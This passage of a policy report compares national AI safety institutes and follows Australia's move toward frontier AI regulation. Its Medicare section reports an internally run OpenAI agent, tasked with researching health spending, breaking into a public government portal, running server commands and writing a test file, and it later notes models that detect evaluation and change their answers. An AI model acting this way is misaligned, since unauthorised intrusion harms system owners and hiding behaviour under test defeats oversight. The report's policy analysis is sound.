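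Fraser criticised the institute's funding, but he also wanted it to have a clearer remit, more independence and stronger powers to hold companies to account. More money would not give it any of these, because it is part of a government department and has no statutory powers.

### The July standards

On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would set Australian Standards for AI in law. The same day, the government created an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to design the standards and prepare the legislation, according to the department's publication *Office of AI*.

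These standards mainly covered data centres and creative work. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce their power use when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. Australian artists and journalists would keep control over whether companies could train AI on their work. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* mentioned safety among the requirements for companies, but set out no duties for developers of frontier models.

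The law firm White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update*, interpreted the announcement as a reversal of the earlier reliance on voluntary standards and concluded that the government now believed AI needed its own rules. That was true of data centres, but Charlton had said days earlier that the government would work through "every relevant agency and regulator" on the safety of AI models, including those for consumer law, medical products, workplace safety and online safety. He said the government would strengthen their powers where necessary, but argued that regulators who already knew their fields could apply rules faster.

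The following week, ministers published a list of AI safety priorities that took the same approach. According to Fraser, it included privacy reform, safety at work, rules for automated government decisions and a "digital duty of care", which might require AI providers to prevent foreseeable harm from their services. He pointed out that most were old plans the government had delayed.

As in the debate over the guardrails, this approach works best for products with an obvious regulator, such as medical devices. It is less clear who would supervise a company's unreleased experimental model.

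### The Medicare portal incident

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This public website belongs to the government agency Services Australia and provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before the break-in, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

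The portal lets anyone request statistics without an account. OpenAI later told Services Australia that its model had found a way to run commands on the server through this public interface. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read patients' records or passwords, deleted anything or kept access to the server.

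On 24 September, Albanese called the incident a "hack" and said the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm that the agent had written files. But OpenAI had already admitted creating a test file in an email to Services Australia that ABC News later obtained.

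Information Age reconstructed the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public |
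| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs the ASD and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Albanese speaks about it publicly |

OpenAI reported the breach 83 days after it happened. The company had apparently not discovered it for up to 54 of those days. It then waited at least 29 days after documenting the incident before sending the email. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened the second delay, but OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely to shorten the first.

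The Australian response was also slow at first. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email and another four days to confirm the weakness. It rated the incident's impact as "low", which was reasonable given the data involved. A briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said the breach had no regulatory implications.

Services Australia did not involve the AI Safety Institute in its initial response. When someone from Gallagher's office asked the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, on 19 September whether the institute had been involved, he replied that the agency had concentrated on confirming and containing the breach. The minister's office suggested informing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Conroy contacted McDonald shortly afterwards.

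This delay probably made little difference to the repair of the website, since the ASD was already helping. But the institute was supposed to monitor how AI systems cause harm in Australia, and it heard about the country's first incident of this kind nine days after OpenAI's email. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia seems to have treated the institute as an obvious place to report it.

OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. It was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

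### The rapid review

The government ordered a rapid review by several agencies, led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the full report, and Albanese suggested this was because of national security.

The review recommended that the government consider a legal deadline for companies to report cyber incidents involving AI agents, as well as misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions. It also recommended that the government explore legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses or weaknesses.

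Other recommendations concerned criminal law. One option was to make the worst breaches of AI regulation crimes. Another was a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

In the Medicare case, a court would have to decide what steps were reasonable. Developers sometimes need to run a model without its usual safeguards to find out what it can do, but they can restrict its internet access or stop it when it tries to enter a system without permission. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI should have done more of this. OpenAI might answer that it had no reason to expect a break-in from an agent that was only researching health spending.

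A criminal offence might also discourage companies from reviewing old records for past incidents, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. The protections for reporting could reduce this problem, but if they were too broad, a careless company could escape punishment by reporting its own mistakes.

Accepting the recommendations did not commit the government to creating any particular offence. The review had asked ministers to "consider" criminal law reform and "explore" protections, so they could do both and still decide against new laws.

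### Six duties for frontier AI companies

On the day it released the recommendations, the government announced that the AI standards would also include safety duties for every frontier AI company that wanted to operate in Australia. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties. The table also includes some questions the government has yet to answer.

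| Duty | Open question |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment | Which controls are sufficient? |
| Identify and manage serious risks | What makes a risk serious? |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | How much access do evaluators get? |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Which incidents count, and how fast is "rapidly"? |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | What must the frameworks contain? |
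| Respond to updated standards and rules | Who updates them, and how much notice do companies get? |

All six duties match recommendations that parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had sent to Albanese in a letter on 12 October. They also resemble parts of the guardrails the government had dropped, especially the parts on testing, risk management and security. But the new duties apply only to frontier AI companies, whereas the guardrails would have covered many companies that used high-risk AI, such as employers with recruitment software.

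Albanese called Australia a "first mover", but that needs qualification. The EU already required providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission had been able to demand access to models since August.

### How the institute and the regulator would divide the work

Under the government's plan, the institute would remain a technical body and the regulator would enforce the law. Information Age reported that, according to officials, the institute would carry out the independent safety assessments of models. Piper Alderman describes a broader role for the institute, providing technical expertise and oversight as global standards develop.

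If a company developed a model that might be able to attack corporate networks, the institute could test how far the model gets and how well its safeguards work. The regulator would use the results, along with the company's own records, to decide whether the company had managed the risk properly. If the company refused to cooperate with the institute, the regulator could penalise it. The institute would therefore gain much stronger access to models without having to impose fines itself.

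Keeping the testers separate from the regulator, as France does with INESIA, may encourage developers to speak openly to the testers. But developers will know that the institute works with the regulator. A company that now shares information voluntarily under a memorandum may become more cautious if it expects the regulator to see everything.

The parliamentary committee proposed a partial solution in its final report in November. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wanted to extend "limited-use protections" for information about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators would not be able to base penalties on information that a company had to give to certain authorities, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

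In the Medicare case, investigators would have needed evidence other than OpenAI's email. Services Australia had server logs, which it checked against OpenAI's account, but it learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. The protection would therefore need clear rules on whether investigators could use evidence they found because of a company's report.

The committee also wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Most frontier models are trained abroad, so it suggested that their developers could meet this requirement through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. A British evaluation might then count in Australia, which would save work but leave the regulator dependent on tests by a foreign government.

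The institute would need many more specialists to do the work itself. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, wanted the government to set skill requirements for independent testers. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" An institute with about A$7.5 million a year could perhaps check a few important claims about each new model, but could hardly place its own evaluators in every major AI company.

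### A change from the July position

The November plan kept part of the approach that Charlton had defended in July. Existing authorities would still deal with unsafe medical products, misleading advertising and most other harms from AI. The new regulator would supervise a small group of companies whose models could affect many fields at once.

But the change was considerable for those companies. In July, Charlton had described an institute that worked closely with regulators and argued for using existing authorities. By November, the government wanted a new authority and duties specific to frontier AI.

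The Medicare incident helps explain why. OpenAI was using the agent internally, and it was not a medical device or a consumer product. Services Australia could repair its website and the police could investigate a crime, but none of the authorities in Charlton's list was obviously responsible for how OpenAI supervised its agents. The incident caused little direct harm, as Albanese acknowledged, but this gap could matter more if an agent broke into a hospital or a power company.

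The incident was one of several causes of the change. The government had already decided in July to legislate AI standards, and the parliamentary committee had recommended the six duties. Albanese also argued that AI companies needed a "social licence", meaning public acceptance of their activities. The breach gave ministers a concrete reason to add model safety to a law that had mostly been about data centres and copyright.

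### What the bill still has to settle

Ministers expected to publish more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the bill in 2027. As of early December, the government had not published a draft, a start date or the size of the penalties. It was also unclear whether directors and senior managers would be personally liable.

The hardest question may be how to define a frontier AI company. The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". That is too imprecise for a law, because today's frontier models will fall behind the cutting edge in a year or two but may still be able to break into a website. The bill could instead set a threshold based on computing power, a model's capability or a company's revenue. A threshold based on computing power is easy to measure but may miss efficient models. Capability is closer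 to the risk, but someone has to test a model to know whether the law applies to it.

The government also has to decide what it means to "operate in Australia". OpenAI has an Australian team and is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), so the law would probably cover it. But the Medicare breach did not depend on OpenAI selling anything in Australia. An agent from a company with no Australian customers could cause a similar breach, and that company might have little reason to pay an Australian fine.

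Australia would have more influence over companies that trained their models there. The government is encouraging them to do so, partly because it expects this to give the authorities better access to frontier developers. The committee recommended that Australian agencies receive early access to frontier models trained in Australia. But companies see the country's copyright rules as an obstacle to local training, and the government has promised not to weaken them. It is considering ways to pay at least some creators whose work companies use, so the institute's future access to models may depend partly on an agreement about using books, songs and journalism for training.

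## Late 2026: money, staff, access to models and powers compared

In late 2026 the British institute was still by far the best funded. Canada was spending about 70% as much on its institute as the United States, and Australia about half as much. None of the national bodies could make a developer hand over a model. Only the British and American institutes clearly tested frontier models before release.

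The table converts budgets into US dollars at approximate rates. "Unconfirmed" marks figures that lack a reliable public source.

| Country | Host | Founding instrument | Yearly budget | Staff | Main function | Legal powers | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office | Government decision, Nov 2023 | $89m (mid-2026) | About 200 (Sept 2025) | Frontier testing and research | None | Yes, by agreement (Oct 2026) |
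| US | NIST | Government decision, Nov 2023 | $10m (Nov 2026) | About 30 (2024) | Testing and standards | None | Yes, by agreement (Oct 2026) |
| Japan | IPA, a public IT agency | Prime minister's instruction, Dec 2023 | Regular budget unconfirmed; one-off $59m (financial year 2025) | 31 (Apr 2026) | Guides and benchmarks | None | No, but planned (Apr 2026) |
| South Korea | ETRI, a public laboratory | Government announcement, May 2024; named in AI Basic Act since Jan 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Risk evaluation and research | None | No public sign |
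| Canada | Industry ministry | Government decision; opened Nov 2024 | $7m (five-year average, reported 2026) | Unconfirmed | Research grants | None | No public sign |
| France | None; four public bodies | Government announcement, Jan 2025 | Unpublished; about $40m set aside in total (2025) | None of its own (2025) | Test methods, help for regulators | None | No public sign |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | Ministerial announcement, Jan 2025 | $0.4m for the whole safety programme (five-year average, 2026) | None known (Nov 2026) | Research by partners | None | No |
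| Kenya | None | One line in the national strategy, Mar 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Not yet defined | None | No |
| Australia | Industry department | Ministerial announcement, Nov 2025 | $5m (average, 2025–26 to 2028–29) | Unpublished | Testing, advice to agencies | None | Unclear |

### Behind the figures

UK AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, on a web page that predates its move to the Cabinet Office. This is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The 2025 spending review set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't say over how many years. Even if spread over five years,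 the new money would provide about three times the American centre's yearly allocation each year.

The American centre has also struggled to keep a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The head of NIST has been standing in since. The centre had no statutory basis in June, when a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to give it one (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

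Japan's $59 million is the second-largest amount in the table, but it comes from a supplementary budget, and some of it pays another agency to study robots. The institute cannot spend the new money on testers until it hires them, and some of its 31 staff have other jobs.

The French and Indian amounts cover wider programmes, of which the institutes are only a part.

Japan's Cabinet Office described its institute's staff and budget as overwhelmingly smaller than those of the British and American bodies. Its figures support this for Britain, but show about as many staff in Japan as in the United States (the American number is from 2024). The American centre tested unreleased models and the Japanese one did not, so staff numbers cannot fully explain the difference in access.

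### Missions that have moved closer together

The later institutes' mandates put more emphasis on helping people use AI. Japan's is the clearest example. Under the Cabinet Office's draft plan, the institute is meant to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its role as supporting public and private efforts to promote safe and secure use. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* calls this an "adoption‑first approach", in which technical evaluation builds the trust that people need before they use AI. An institute with this mission may be reluctant to publish bad news about a popular product, but if it never publishes any, people will have little reason to trust its approval.

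India puts local languages and social conditions first, while France and Australia emphasise helping regulators. National security was originally more prominent in the founders' work, but Japan's plans now include it too. Under the draft, the Japanese institute would help prevent AI incidents that threaten the state and would share information with the defence ministry and the national cybersecurity office.

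The British government now also argues that AI security work encourages adoption. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the institute's £5 million Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project, is meant to raise public confidence and so lead more of the economy to adopt AI. HM Treasury similarly said its security package would "help drive adoption across businesses and public services". The British institute's tests have changed less than the reasons ministers give for funding them, and still concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks.

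The American centre has moved towards both industry and national security. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of its senior officials, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the British institute's change of name. The Indian projects on bias and the French tools for regulators cover some of these neglected areas. Neither the American centre nor the British institute appears to have made local languages or help for regulators a main task.

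### Four kinds of access

What an institute can learn about a model depends heavily on how it gets to use it.

#### A public interface

Anyone can send prompts to a released model through its website or an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. This is enough to test how the model responds to users, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Marathi as in English. All nine governments could run such tests.

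Measuring what the model could do without its safeguards is much harder. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about making a weapon, and the model refuses 90 and answers eight of the other ten correctly. The tester knows that a criminal could get at least eight correct answers, but not whether the model could answer the 90 questions it refused. Rewording those questions may produce more answers. The developer can also record the questions, block the account or change the model during the test.

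Some governments have had access to a model that is not on general sale. Japan's government and some of its banks got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised it during a visit in May, according to Kyodo's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Japan wanted the model for cyber defence. Other organisations were already using it, so neither Japan's access nor the access the EU's cybersecurity agency received later was a pre-release test.

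#### Open weights

Testers can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer never sees the questions and cannot change their copy. They can examine the model's internal calculations and give another institute exactly the same version to check their results. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which would help answer the question about the 90 refusals.

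Any institute with enough computing power and people who know how to use it can test open-weight models. India has plenty of unused chips. Japan has already run a cyber test on an open-weight model, and the network used such models in much of its joint testing.

The main drawback of testing only open-weight models is that a government may discover a dangerous skill months after the leading closed models acquired it, when anyone can already download a model that has it. The British institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills.

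#### Early access by agreement

A developer can let an institute test a model before release, while there is still time to fix any faults the testers find. Sometimes the institute gets a version unavailable to the public. If some safeguards are switched off in that version, testers can also measure abilities that would be masked in the released model.

The British institute has the most experience with access to models. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak obtained promises of pre-release access from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. By 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its former host department, DSIT (2026). The report does not give the number of tests done before release.

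Such agreements can fail without the public knowing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that nobody has to tell the British parliament or public when a developer refuses access. A newspaper revealed Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos 5.1. The government could partly fix this cheaply by publishing a list of the models it has asked to test and the developers' answers.

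The American government can also affect its allies' access to models. On 12 October 2026 Britain's AI minister said the country would keep its early access to the latest US models, after reports that the White House had restricted it (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). He also confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Britain's access therefore seems to depend on good relations with Washington as well as with the companies.

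In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary system of early access to models. Developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If these partners include foreign institutes, those institutes may get models later than the US government does. The White House finalised the rules in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is hard to tell how much time foreign institutes would have with a model before its release.

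Japan and Australia have memorandums with developers, but neither has announced a guarantee of early access. There is no public sign that the other later institutes test unreleased models.

#### Access required by law

A legal right to access matters most when a developer does not want to cooperate. It lets an evaluator choose which model to examine and compare the results with the company's own records. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* identifies the EU AI Office as the only body of this kind with regulatory authority. Since August 2026, that authority has included the power to demand access to models. Australia has proposed requiring frontier companies to allow independent evaluation, but the proposal is not yet law.

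Two members of the US House introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would create a similar duty. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to test whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would therefore be effective only with a well-staffed testing team. Because the testing would go to an intelligence agency, the safety centre at NIST might gain little from the bill.

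Even a legal right to access every part of a model does not guarantee a valid test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjust their answers. An institute with the weights has more ways to investigate this than one with only a public interface, but it needs researchers who can do the work.

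### What comparative studies measure

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues grouped the first institutes by their features and functions. In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office instead compared national strategies and identified three types: the British and American institutes that test in-house, the institutes that rely on outside researchers, and an EU type based on law and market rules, with France as its example.

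This classification is useful for deciding where to hire testers, but France does not fit it well. INESIA helps regulators without having their powers, and its research programme partly resembles Canada's approach. The comparison also leaves out India, Kenya and Australia. Japan's Cabinet Office drew it up to support expanding its own institute, which may explain why the office stressed how far behind the country was.

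The broadest recent comparison is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. It uses 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical evaluation and on checking whether developers keep their commitments. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents.

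The finding fits the later institutes well, since several governments announced a body long before it could test anything. But a study based on public information can miss secret or unpublished tests, and countries with large intelligence agencies may be better prepared than they appear. The conference is based in China, and the project's two leaders are Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The study does not rank countries, and it excludes military uses of AI.

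### Whether small institutes should test frontier models

The first argument for specialising is the shortage of staff. Australia's $5 million a year has to pay for four teams, only one of which mainly tests models. If Australia, Canada and South Korea each built their own simulated company network for cyber tests, they would compete for the same few specialists and produce similar results. Developers would also have to support every test, often in the last few weeks before a release. They might reasonably prefer to work with one or two experienced institutes and to keep copies of an unreleased model in as few places as possible.

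A small institute could then spend its money on work that larger ones are unlikely to do, such as India's projects on bias or France's methods for regulators.

Several countries could also avoid duplication by sharing an institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes one for all of Africa, building on Kenya's part in the network. The institute would test locally developed models, study regional risks and seek the computing power to evaluate frontier models. It could afford specialists that Kenya alone could not, but governments would first have to agree on who would host and fund it.

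The main objection is that specialisation makes a country dependent on its partners. The American centre shows that a partner can quickly become less useful. By August 2026, Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The Associated Press reported that some critics now worry its findings could be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither outcome would oblige it to share more with foreign governments.

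The founders may also have good reason to withhold some results, because a detailed account of how a model attacked a computer network could help a criminal repeat the attack. A country that relies on British tests may therefore learn that a model is dangerous without receiving enough detail to protect its own systems. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) examines the opportunities and risks of sharing with the network of institutes and makes a tentative proposal.

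Relying on one tester also makes mistakes harder to find. In the network's cyber exercise, a wrong file name caused several attempts to fail, and the participants discovered this only by examining individual runs. If only one institute tests a model and it publishes just the score, nobody else can catch such an error.

Supporters of specialisation can reply that another testing team would not solve the access problem. Even excellent Australian testers could not examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. But they could repeat a partner's test once the model was publicly available. They could also judge whether the original test was any good, which is difficult for officials who have never run one.

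Governments might instead rely on private evaluators, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted. Countries would then not have to pay for large teams, but AI companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors of the American bill, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would still have if companies chose their own evaluators. One answer is that governments would need to check the evaluators' work.

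Japan is trying to move from specialisation to doing its own testing. The ruling party's digital policy committee wanted developers to commission the Japanese institute to evaluate frontier models before release. The institute would work with other public agencies and private organisations at first, and later by itself. This would give it time to learn, but developers would still have to choose it over the more experienced British testers.

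A cheaper compromise is to specialise but keep a few people who can repeat part of a partner's work. For example, if the British institute reports that a model completed 70% of a large set of tasks, a smaller institute could rerun ten of them, chosen at random. If the model completes only two, something is probably wrong, because two or fewer successes would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the 70% figure were right. Five successes would be only weak evidence of a problem, since five or fewer would occur about 15% of the time. A small team could thus catch a large error but would often miss a modest one.

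The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. A small team could check a partner's result only if the partner shared the tasks and test settings as well as the score. A partner may be willing to share ordinary coding problems, but is much less likely to share questions about biological weapons.
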